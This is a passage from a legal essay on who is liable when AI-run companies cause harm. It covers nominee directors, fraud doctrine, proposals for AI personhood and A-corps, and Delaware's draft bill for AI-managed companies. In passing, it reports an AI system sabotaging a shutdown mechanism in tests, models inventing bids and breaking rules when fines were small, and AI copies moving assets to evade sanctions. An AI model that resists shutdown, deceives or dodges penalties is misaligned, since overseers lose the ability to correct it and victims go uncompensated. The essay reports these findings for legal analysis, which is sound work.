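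A court might still reach the founder if he had gone on taking the profits, since he would look like a hidden owner. Otherwise, the firm has to prove that he was careless at the launch. Arbel and colleagues think that a company does not shield someone who negligently creates a harmful AI system. But the launch was three years ago, and by now the system may run on a model that did not exist then. It also becomes harder to call the launch careless the longer the system has worked well.

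LoPucki lists avoiding liability as one reason people would start such companies. The founder sets a general goal, such as maximising profit, and leaves the methods to the program. If the founder is itself a company that dissolves after the launch, victims have nobody left to sue for failing to supervise. LoPucki notes that this may not work everywhere. Under German law, shareholders of a limited company who intentionally or through gross negligence let an ineligible person manage it are liable to the company for the resulting damage. That rule refers to a "person", so a court would have to extend it to software.

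The construction firm has lost its claims against the director and the operator, who have $530,000 between them. Most of those claims were weak, though, so the victim of an ordinary mistake is not much worse off. Victims of a reckless or dishonest owner lose the most, because a court could have made that owner pay. Society also loses an owner with a reason to prevent the next accident, since someone with a $100,000 stake to lose might at least ask whether anyone tests the updates.

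### Whose knowledge counts

The claims over the bad update did not depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose instead that the AI system had won the construction firm's business by falsely claiming that an outside auditor had tested the tool. This is plausible, since AI models have invented suppliers' bids in Andon Labs' simulations. The firm could still sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. But deceit, the English civil claim for fraud, requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. New Law Journal, summarising an article by the lawyer Mary Young, says that fraudulent intent remains difficult to prove when an AI system produces the inaccurate statement.

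How much a victim gets can depend on whether it can prove fraud. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for example at a year's fees, but in English law a company cannot use such a cap to limit its liability for its own fraud. If the firm couldn't prove fraud, a valid cap might reduce its $2,000,000 claim to a few thousand dollars, less than it would have got from the liquidator.

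Many crimes also require knowledge or purpose, which a company can have only through its people. English law traditionally looked for a "directing mind and will", meaning someone senior enough to count as the company itself. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop overcharged for washing powder because its manager had not checked the stock, and the House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior to count. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) applies the doctrine to an AI system that invents environmental claims, and warns that a prosecution could be harder without a culpable officer.

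Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a senior manager's offence can count as the company's. The law defines a senior manager as an individual with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The invoice company's AI system has such a role but is not an individual.

American law is broader. Under *respondeat superior*, a company can be guilty because of what an ordinary employee did at work. But *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that this doctrine still requires a culpable human whose intent the law can attribute to the company. Some courts have gone further and combined what different employees knew, an approach that *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) calls the collective knowledge doctrine. In the invoice company, neither the director nor the operator knew about the false audit claim, so a court would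 have no knowledge to combine.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a clear responsibility gap in crimes involving AI agents. Liability is easy to assign when a user deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. In the other scenarios, the paper finds that somebody would be liable in 10 of 20 outcomes, and only if that person had the necessary knowledge or intent, or was negligent.

### Proposals for filling the gap

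Legislatures could stop requiring intent. US regulators already hold companies to account for misleading environmental claims regardless of intent, as *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* notes, though criminal law has traditionally resisted this approach for fraud. Strict liability works better for compensation than for punishment, because compensation only has to settle who should bear a loss. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should impose strict liability on everyone who deploys an AI agent. They worry that it would discourage the use of agents unless deployers also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

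*Operational Agency* proposes the smaller change of treating the way an AI system operates as evidence of human fault. If the operator had told the system to maximise sales, seen it lie to customers in testing and released it anyway, a jury could infer that he was reckless. This would leave the definitions of crimes unchanged, but it depends on finding the right human. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. A prosecutor who looked for the human nearest to the invoice company's system would find the woman who is paid $400 a month to sign.

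*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also proposes treating AI agents as equivalent to human agents, so that the rules on vicarious liability apply to them. This would close the gap the taskforce identified in English law and give victims a claim against the company even if no human had been careless, but it would not give the company any more money to pay them.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers compensating victims by making the agent's human sponsor pay, requiring insurance, or having the agent post cryptocurrency as collateral. It proposes starting with sponsors and moving gradually towards the other two. Collateral covers losses only up to its value, so $100,000 in collateral would have left most of the construction firm's loss uncovered. The paper objects that sponsors would keep tight control over their agents to limit their liability, but for victims that control is the main reason to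 make sponsors liable. Insurance seems the best fit for an LLC with no sponsor, if the law requires it before the founder leaves. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by AI would set its own liability rules.

### LoPucki's argument about crime

LoPucki argues that companies run by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime. A program without a company can already encrypt people's files and collect a ransom, but it would struggle to rent premises, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud and might be discovered at any time. A company gives it a lawful identity that other businesses readily accept.

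Bayern argued in 2015 that a program gains little from controlling a company, because it can do nearly as much with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that almost any human would refuse to go beyond some point, and that police can threaten a human with prison. Human collaborators are also harder to copy than software. The nominee trade weakens LoPucki's point about refusal, since Philip Croshaw lent his name to thousands of companies without knowing what they did. But a court could question Croshaw and ban him, which it could not do to a program.

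LoPucki argues that governments compete to register companies, a business that brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. He expects any state that banned algorithmic control to lose customers to a state that allowed it. A program could also register copies of its company in several places. In his example, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban such companies, so if a program had a company in each, on average one would survive. The chance that at least one survived would be about 65% if the ten decisions were independent, but a scandal big enough to provoke one ban would probably provoke others.

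Courts and businesses also have ways to act against a company that has no human to punish:

- A court can seize its assets. LoPucki objects that an order against one copy does not touch the others. But each copy needs money, and if the invoice company split its $100,000 three ways, each would have about $33,000. Arbel and colleagues add that an AI agent which cannot pay for computing cannot run at all. Seizure works less well against a crypto wallet whose key only the program holds.

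- A state can dissolve it. This is a weak sanction, since LoPucki found that a new company could cost as little as $70, and software can now do the paperwork.

- Banks and suppliers can refuse to deal with it. This is probably the strongest sanction, because it attacks the access to ordinary commerce that made the company useful in the first place. A memberless LLC should already fail an American bank's ownership check if it answers truthfully.

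A dishonest program could lie to the bank, as human criminals do. LoPucki cites an experiment by Sharman, who asked 54 formation firms in 22 countries for an anonymous company and found 17 that would form one without independent proof of his identity. He bought a Nevada corporation with nominee directors and shareholders, and one of the five largest US banks gave it an account based on a scanned driving licence with an out-of-date address. LoPucki takes this as evidence that AI-run companies would get past identity checks. It is at least as good evidence that human criminals already do, so better ownership checks would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever ran a company.

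LoPucki's prediction about competition has a mixed record. In 2018 he thought ownership reporting had little chance in the United States and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act three years later, so competition had not made reform impossible. But the Treasury has since exempted nearly every company the Act covered, which is close to the outcome he expected. The UK and the EU have tightened their ownership checks over the same period.

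## What legal personhood for AI would change

In LoPucki's criminal companies, software would rely on the company's legal status because it has none of its own. A legislature could instead grant the software some legal status. The effect would depend on which of the capacities that make up personhood the statute granted.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems a small set of rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs such as negligence. The table assumes that a legislature has given an AI system these rights and the matching liabilities, and otherwise treats it like a company. The middle column describes the English invoice business as it stands, except in the last row.

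| Capacity | What an AI-directed company already achieves | What personhood would add |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | The company owns the $70,000, the code and the domain name | The system could own assets that the operator could not take back |
| Making contracts | The system's orders bind the company | The system would be a party and would owe the price |
| Suing | The company can sue if the people in charge of it decide to | The system could sue, and others could sue it |
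| Instructing a nominee enforceably | The director complies out of habit, and only the operator or the company could enforce her agreement | The system could enforce its own contract with her, within limits |
| Owning shares | The operator, or a nominee for him, has every vote | The system could vote the director out |
| Being a trust beneficiary | Nothing, because a trust for software fails | The system could take a trustee to court |
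| Being registered as a controller | The register names the operator | Nothing, where the definition requires a human |
| Paying tax | The company pays tax on its profits | The system would owe tax on its own income |
| Being fined or dissolved | A court can fine the company and the state can dissolve it, but the software can keep running | A fine could take the system's own assets, and the state could withdraw its status |
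| Holding constitutional rights | US companies have some, such as free speech | Nothing automatically |

### Money, shares and lawsuits

The right to contract would add little if the system had no property. If it signed the $18,000 hosting contract in its own name, it would have no money to pay the provider. Chesterman calls the liability of a machine that owns nothing "an empty formality". Sensible people would deal with the system only if the operator gave it some assets or the company paid it for its work.

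Once the system owned something, the right to sue would matter most. If it earned 60% of the company's shares, it could vote to remove the director, and if the operator refused to recognise the transfer, it could ask a court to compel him to. At present he can ignore anything the system writes. A trust of the shares for the system would no longer fail for lack of someone to enforce it. The system could probably also be the enforcer of a purpose trust, or direct a trustee, because the statutes require a "person" in those roles.

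An AI system with its own income would be a separate taxpayer from the company, and a legislature would have to decide where it was resident for tax purposes. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this puzzle, in which a robot's body is in one municipality and its server is in another.

Ownership registers could become less informative. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, so an official who found that an AI system owned a company's shares would have to look for the human behind it, as she would if another company owned them. The system's operator might no longer own anything, and the system would add another layer between him and the business.

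The effect of legal personhood on constitutional rights is the hardest to predict. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court applied free speech protection to corporations. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks the law on business corporations could support an argument for AI rights, because courts reason by analogy. The analogy could go badly wrong if it were extended to voting. Alexander and colleagues note that letting corporations vote would give several votes to the people who run them, and software is much easier to multiply than corporations are.

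### The nominee would become an ordinary agent

If the system were a person, it could itself hire the woman who is paid $400 a month to sign documents. Except when she was acting as a director, she would legally be its agent. If it asked her to rent an office in its name, she would have to follow its lawful instructions and act loyally, and the system would owe the rent. It could sue her for stealing the deposit, she could sue it for her fee, and the landlord could sue it too. It could also hold a power of attorney without going through the operator.

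If an AI system were a legal person and appointed a nominee director, she would still owe her duties to the company and could not surrender her discretion to the system. The system would be in the same position as a human who appoints a nominee. It could dismiss her if it held the shares, but it could not make her approve a hosting contract. It would have more control over a nominee shareholder, who normally has to vote as the beneficiary directs.

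Legal personhood would also bring burdens, since the AI system could then be a shadow director and owe the company duties. Where nominees must disclose whom they act for, a nominee acting for the system would have to name it. Personhood would also let the system's operator argue in his defence that the system, not he, gave the instructions. Chesterman worries that people could hide behind AI personhood in this way.

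### Board seats that would stay closed

Legal personhood alone would not let an AI system become a director where the law requires directors to be natural persons. Delaware has treated companies as persons for centuries and still does not let them sit on a corporation's board. An AI system with company-like status would face the same restriction in Delaware, Germany, Switzerland and Hungary.

Legal personhood would also let an AI system hold other offices. The invoice company could appoint the system as a second director beside the woman, at least until the UK's ban on non-human directors takes effect. A French company could appoint the system as a director if the system named a permanent representative. The biggest change would be in Delaware LLCs, where a manager can be any "person". An LLC could name the system as its manager without relying on Bayern's argument that a program is a term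 of the operating agreement.

A legislature could go further and class some AI systems as natural persons. Even then, language models might not qualify as directors in Nevada or Australia, because directors there must be at least 18 and no language model is that old.

### Which thing would be the person

A statute that made "the AI system" a legal person would have to define the system. The invoice business runs on a model that its supplier also runs for thousands of other customers. The business also uses the operator's instructions and a store of saved notes, and several copies of the model may be working at once.

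If the model were the legal person, the same person would also be running the company's competitors, and the construction firm's $2,000,000 claim would fall on all of them together. If each running copy were a person, the one that ordered the hosting might no longer exist when the bill arrived. The instructions and notes are a better candidate because they distinguish this system from others. But the operator can copy them in seconds, and the supplier will eventually replace the model that reads them. If the operator copied them the day before the judgment, the law would need a rule about which copy owed the money and which owned the bank account.

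Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of identifying which AI is responsible with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent listed in the logs as having approved the change.

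An investigator would want to know which human is responsible for an action and which AI agent took it. "Thin" identity connects the action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting thing with reasonably consistent goals, which matters because a penalty has to fall on whatever made the decision. In a thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty. If each twin is content so long as either of them succeeds, they will pass assets and blame back and forth, and only punishing both will work.

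Two copies of one model with instructions to book flights to different cities might cooperate or compete, and an observer may not be able to tell which from their behaviour. Blycha and colleagues add that an AI agent can now create other agents, including lasting copies that do their own work, without any record of what each one is authorised to do. The human responsible for the first agent may not know that the others exist.

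### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would count companies instead of AI agents. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Proposals of this kind have some political support. According to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. Delaware's draft bill would create its own form of company managed by AI.

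Each A-corp would have a unique number and a secret digital key. Its owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then do anything the company may lawfully do. The manager could issue and cancel tokens that give other agents limited permissions, as in the delegation scheme of South and colleagues. One agent might be allowed only to inspect the network settings, while another could spend up to $100. A supplier would check each token against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

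The law would treat all copies with valid tokens as a single actor, the company. The company could not argue that a copy had acted outside its job, since the law would not recognise the copy. An action without a valid token would not be the company's. This rule suits purchases better than accidents, because a pedestrian hit by a car has no chance to check its token first.

Arbel and colleagues also expect the copies to behave as one actor in practice. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve nearly any goal, and the A-corp would own both. So a manager with the key would give broad powers only to agents whose goals it had reason to trust, and narrow powers to the rest. In their example, the copy that wants to fly to Istanbul lets the copy that wants to go to Copenhagen research car services to the airport, and extends its powers as trust grows. Managers will sometimes misjudge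 which agents to trust. An A-corp whose agents pursue conflicting goals will waste its money, run out of computing power and close, so the surviving A-corps should be the ones with consistent goals.

The reasoning comes from the economics of ordinary firms, and there is little evidence yet that AI managers would be so careful. If Claudius had held an A-corp's key and handed it to the staff member it mistook for the head of its shop, the A-corp could not have disowned what the new holder did with it. Choosing similar agents also has a drawback, since they can share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

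Identifiable humans would have to own every A-corp, which would rule out a company like Bayern's memberless LLC. The registry would list the owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was recorded there. Victims could sue the A-corp, so its owners could lose whatever they had invested. Arbel and colleagues would otherwise keep limited liability, subject to the usual grounds for veil piercing, but an owner who ordered the wrongdoing would be liable directly. They are open to making owners pay all of an A-corp's debts if limited liability works badly in practice.

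If the invoice business were an A-corp, the system could sign the hosting contract with its key, and nobody would need to pay a woman $400 a month to sign it. If the operator had registered truthfully, the construction firm would know at once that he owned the company. But it would still collect only about $50,000, because identifying the owner does not add to the company's assets. A dishonest operator could register a nominee as the owner, as he can on other registers.

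Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. Accident victims don't choose who injures them, some agents will present false credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

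### Fictional personhood and legal identity

An A-corp would not make the AI system a person. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a man who runs an art supply business. He is legally separate from his company and would still be a person if a court dissolved it. He can control the company because he was already a person. An AI system is not, so if a legislature created a company for it, the company would have rights but the system would still be property. They call the company's status fictional personhood, which the law creates for its own purposes. New Zealand gave the Whanganui river a similar status, and people hold offices and bring lawsuits on its behalf.

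The other kind of legal personhood is legal identity, which a birth certificate usually documents for a human. The state recognises someone who already exists rather than creating them. Legal identity brings rights that a state cannot simply revoke, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. A fictional person has only the rights a legislature finds useful, and a court can dissolve it or hold its owners liable. Alexander and colleagues think the two kinds cannot blend, so an A-corp could never gain legal identity.

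An A-corp could own property, make contracts, pay tax and be sued, but an ordinary company can already do all of these. A-corp status would not help the AI system against the company's owners. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it. They suggest that a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AI agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary, but the agents would have no right to it.

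Alexander and colleagues also doubt that a company's officers could have a duty to "listen" to an AI system, because in law an object cannot speak. Bayern's view that an agreement can adopt a program's output seems to answer this well, but the system would still have no remedy if the officers ignored it.

They would leave today's systems as property, but think legal identity may be the more coherent choice for some future systems that resemble humans closely enough. They imagine an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. Someone would still have to decide which thing the certificate described. The counting problem is also worse here than for companies, because a government can give a company a number but is supposed to recognize a natural person who already exists.

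### Whether sanctions would work on an AI system

If an AI system were a legal person, it could be sued and fined. A fine deters a system only if the system acts to keep what the fine would take. Arbel and colleagues argue that this requires no fear or pain, because a system that plans towards a goal will avoid actions that would lose it the resources it needs. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that a judge could bar a lawbreaking system from using computing power.

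Salib and Goldstein argue that fines would do little to deter AI systems under present law. An AI company can shut down, retrain or delete a system whose goals turn out to be inconvenient, possibly before a court rules, so a system that expects this has little more to lose. On their account, AI systems would first need rights to hold property and make contracts, so that a court would have something to take.

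Evidence on whether current models respond sensibly to penalties is mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. The rule required suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest without one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time.

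The models that changed their behavior treated a small fine as a cost of doing business, as many companies do. But they did not weigh costs consistently. When the rule was worded as optional and a $7,200 fine was likely, breaking it was plainly more expensive than complying, yet Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time. The employer would also have paid the fines, so the experiment does not show how an AI system would protect its own money. Stronger models have been released since.

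*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes another experiment, on punishment among equals. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player, so the group gained from sharing, but each player did better by holding back. When human players could punish one another, contributions in the last round rose by about twelve tokens. Among the AI agents, they fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Agents punished in one round showed almost no tendency to retaliate in the next.

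Some agents keep no memory between tasks, so they cannot learn from a penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs rules for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, concludes that sanctions on these agents must include technical enforcement as well as deterrence. It requires the agents' operators to check whether any are under sanction.

Copying weakens deterrence in a different way. If a system's goal is only that the invoice business prosper, deleting one copy is no penalty while another can carry on, but deletion is a severe penalty if its goal is to run the business itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early runs. Telling the models that the machine held their only copy made those that already resisted shutdown resist more often, which suggests that the existence of other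 copies affects how at least some models behave. A system could also move its money to a copy before the court ruled. The law can already undo such transfers between humans, but a court would first need to know that the copy existed.

Punishing a whole model would harm other people's businesses. In a radio report carried by WLRN (2026), Katherine Forrest asked how anyone could put on trial a model that is "everywhere in the cloud". The report mentions mandatory retraining and deletion as possible punishments. Retraining might be a useful repair, but the retrained system may no longer have the goals that led to the offence, so it is hard to say who has been punished.

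What a state could do to an AI system would also depend on the kind of personhood the system had. A state can dissolve a company at its discretion, so an A-corp would raise no new difficulty. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that if an AI system had legal identity and a right to go on existing, US law would make permanent deletion hard to justify but would allow a state to suspend the system and store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its current state. They compare this with quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict a person's liberty without ending their life. Suspension would be a weak punishment, though, for a system that had no deadline and did not notice the time it was suspended.

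A sanction must also be worth imposing. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a very capable system that can trade with humans or steal from them. The threat of punishment deters the system only if humans would be better off punishing it than tolerating the theft. Otherwise, the system can expect them to do nothing. If a hospital depended on an AI system for its daily work, a court might hesitate to order the system switched off over an unpaid fine.

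Cutting off access avoids most of these doubts because it does not rely on the system's goals. If a court cancelled an A-corp's key, the company could no longer order or pay through any business that checked the registry. The operator could set up a new company with the same instructions and notes the next day, so the order would have to bind the operator too.

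## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

No government has created an A-corp, but Delaware has drafted a company form that resembles one. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent manages. AICs could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state supervises selected firms as they try something new and can lift some of its rules for them. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that no legislator had yet introduced the bill.

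### One member and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member, which owns the company, supplies its capital and designates an AI agent as its manager. The manager runs the business and must record each action it takes. A public certificate names the member and the registered agent, states that an AI agent manages the company, and describes the company's purpose. The company may act only within that purpose, which cannot be banking.

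Under section 81-102(22), the word "person" covers an AI agent only where the draft refers to the manager, so the legal person is the AIC, not the AI system. *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits, but under the draft the company would own the assets. The agent could not be the company's member either, because the member must be a living human or a Delaware company, partnership or statutory trust.

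Even this narrow personhood has an effect, because the draft also makes the manager a legal agent of the AIC, which software cannot be today. If the invoice business were an AIC, its AI system could sign the $18,000 hosting contract itself, as the manager of an A-corp could. A court could probably also hold the company responsible for its manager's wrongs without finding that a human was careless, which is not possible for software under English law at present.

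The AI system would gain no rights under the draft law. The operating agreement binds the agent, the company and the member, but only the company and the member can enforce it. John Nay, whose company Norm Ai works with the state on the proposal, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the AIC in *Fortune* in July. They wrote in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026) that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but section 81-702 lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name.

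The member can also dissolve the company at any time, and no rule prevents it from designating a different agent. The member may retrain the agent too, as long as the operating agreement still accurately summarizes the agent's "structure, abilities, and training".

### Admission and supervision

A committee would decide who may form an AIC. It would have ten voting members: the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, four appointees of the governor (two lawyers and two people with AI experience), and two appointees of the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State would also run the programme from day to day and set the minimum capital for each AIC. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because disputes over AIC transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, whose appeals the state Supreme Court hears. The Chief Justice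 could send a designee, but that would not fully solve the problem.

Only Delaware entities can apply to the sandbox. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes the member as either a company or a human. That matches the draft's general definition, but the sandbox rules do not admit individuals.

The applicant must set out the risks to customers and outsiders, prove that it has enough capital and swear that it can shut the agent down. It also lists the Delaware laws from which it wants an exemption. The agency that administers a law can veto an exemption from it, and nobody can get an exemption from criminal or consumer protection law. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and no court can review the decision.

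An AIC's customers must also be organisations, because it may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this would exclude a shop like Andon Market, which sells to walk-in customers, and would require the invoice business to turn away sole traders. The drafters may not have intended this, since the AIC must also tell each counterparty how to make a consumer protection complaint. The restriction would protect consumers from bad purchases but would not help a bystander whom an AIC injures.

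Before it deals with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose its member's name, the date the test ends and the fact that the state does not endorse it. A counterparty that goes ahead accepts the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, as the only forum for disputes. The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the law, gone beyond its approved plan or acted against the state's interests. The member can appeal to the committee but no further.

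The schedule leaves little time to learn from the tests. The programme would open within six months of the bill's enactment and last 30 months, and the whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. One test may last up to 24 months, but a company that joined a year after the programme opened would have at most 18 months. The committee's final report is due six months after the last test ends, and the act could have expired by then. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate", but legislators might have to vote on an extension before the final report is finished, and interim reports are optional.

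Outsiders would learn less than legislators, because the draft exempts the records that participants give the state from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Quinn identifies this exemption as a problem for accountability. A business considering a deal with an AIC could read its certificate but would have no right to see the member's reports on how the test was going. The programme would then depend heavily on how closely the committee read those reports.

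### Stricter rules for registered agents

An ordinary Delaware LLC can be its own registered agent, but an AIC could not. Under section 81-109, the agent would have to already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs. It would also need an office in the state where an officer, director or managing agent is generally present in person, so a mail-forwarding service would not qualify. The Secretary of State could issue rules on how agents verify the identity of the people they deal with, and could ask the Court of Chancery to bar an agent that broke them, which would put the agent's other business at risk.

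The AIC must give its registered agent instructions for notifying the AI agent and the contact details of a "member representative", who must be a living human. The registered agent forwards every lawsuit to both the company and the representative, so a human receives the papers even if only software reads the company's inbox. If a plaintiff cannot reach the registered agent, she can deliver the papers to the Secretary of State, who must notify the representative.

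The representative accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts by taking the job, but does not have to own any part of the member or work for it. A professional nominee could do the job for a fee. The human who receives a lawsuit might then not know what the company does, but would know whom to contact.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

When the invoice company's AI system falsely claimed that an auditor had tested its product, the construction firm had trouble proving fraud because no human at the company knew of the claim. Section 81-103 would largely solve that problem. It presumes that the AIC and its AI agent know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training, so the AIC could hardly deny knowing that no auditor had tested the product. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual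 would foresee.

The words "can derive" are broad, because a strong model can work out a great many things if asked, perhaps including the fact that an untested update mixes up account numbers. Companies are not normally presumed to know everything a clever employee could have discovered. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, and Fasken considers it uncertain how these rules would work in practice.

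The presumption of intent would be hardest to use in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. A prosecutor who relied on section 81-103 would face the same objection. The presumption is safer in a civil case, where the construction firm could use it to prove deceit. Neither presumption applies to the member who owns the company, so proof of what the AI agent knew would bring a judgment against the company but not against the member.

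### Who stands behind the member

The draft prevents AICs from using either of Bayern's routes to a company without human owners, the memberless LLC and the pair of LLCs that own each other. Section 81-601 dissolves an AIC when it has no member, whereas a Delaware LLC gets 90 days to find a new one. Section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. A member that dissolves or goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, so an AIC could outlast its owner only until it was wound up.

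However, the member of a sandbox AIC is a Delaware entity, and the draft leaves the state's LLC statute unchanged. The member could therefore be one of two ordinary LLCs, each the sole owner of the other. The AIC would always have a member and no AIC would own another, but no human would own any part of the AIC, even indirectly.

The committee could reject that applicant, and probably would if it noticed. It would have some clues, because applicants must name a human contact and disclose their key personnel's convictions and lawsuits. But the draft does not require the application form to ask who owns the applicant, and the federal government no longer collects that information from US companies. The committee could add a question about beneficial owners, though a later committee would find it harder to drop the question if the statute required it.

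In the more likely case, the operator of the invoice business would own the member LLC himself. The public certificate would name the LLC but not him. A customer trying to find out who was behind the AIC would be in much the same position as a customer of any other Delaware LLC.

### The $2,000,000 loss under the draft

Suppose the operator moves the invoice business into an AIC with the same $100,000 in assets, including $70,000 in cash. He forms an ordinary Delaware LLC, Holdco, to be its member. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, so assume it is $50,000. The AI agent then releases the untested update, and the construction firm loses $2,000,000.

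Section 81-303 makes the company's debts its own, as any LLC statute does. It also protects the member from claims that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harmful act occurred. This second protection matters more for an AI-directed company than for an ordinary one, because current law treats software as the tool of whoever uses it.

The member loses its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include a violation that the person "should have known" the law prohibited. The member is also liable if it knew or should have known that the company was doing business outside its stated purpose and allowed it to continue. An owner who never reads the logs could be liable under this second exception, but it does not apply to a faulty update of the company's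 own product.

So Holdco's protection depends on the company's capital. To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its cash must also at least equal the minimum capital, and its assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum.

| | Before the update | After the update |
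|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Liabilities | None | $2,000,000 |
| Assets needed | More than $50,000 | More than $2,050,000 |
| Shortfall | None | Just over $1,950,000 |

The AIC passed both numerical tests on the day of the update, so Holdco has a good argument that section 81-303 protects it. The construction firm could reply that $100,000 was never enough for a business whose mistakes can misdirect millions of dollars. If a court agreed, Holdco would lose that protection, but the firm would still have to show that the AIC was Holdco's instrument or agent.

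But sections 81-402 and 81-403 may undo much of what section 81-303 does. They require the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", make the member liable to the company for that money, and let any creditor enforce the obligation on the company's behalf. The update leaves the AIC just over $1,950,000 short. On a literal reading, the construction firm could make Holdco pay that amount into the AIC, which could then pay the firm in full. The member would still not be liable for the company's debts, but it would have to give the company enough money to pay them.

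Holdco would have several answers:

- Section 81-303 excludes liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Ordinary LLC statutes contain similar words beside a duty to pay promised contributions, and the two rules fit together there because the member has promised a definite amount. A court could try to preserve the shield here by limiting the duty to the minimum capital.

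- The draft has another remedy for a company that is short of capital, since a creditor can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it.

- Section 81-704 requires the AIC to reimburse its member for amounts it incurs in lawsuits because it is the member. The exceptions do not mention missing contributions, so Holdco might claim the $1,950,000 back from the company it had just paid. The result is circular, which suggests that the drafters did not have a claim of this size in mind.

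The construction firm's reading is closer to the draft's wording on contributions, because a missing contribution is Holdco's own debt and the draft expressly lets creditors collect it. Holdco's reading is closer to the aim of the principal drafter, the Delaware lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox was to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

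Even if the construction firm wins this argument, it can collect only what Holdco has. The draft requires an applicant to prove that it is itself adequately capitalised, but not to remain so after admission. If Holdco has $60,000 left and the liquidation costs $20,000 as before, the firm would receive about $110,000 from the two companies together, or 5.5% of its loss. That is roughly twice what it could expect from the English company's assets. If the member were an established software company with $5,000,000 to spare, the firm could recover its whole loss.

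Holdco's ordinary LLC liability shield would protect the operator's own $500,000. The firm could still sue him for his own carelessness, but it would face the same difficulties as before.

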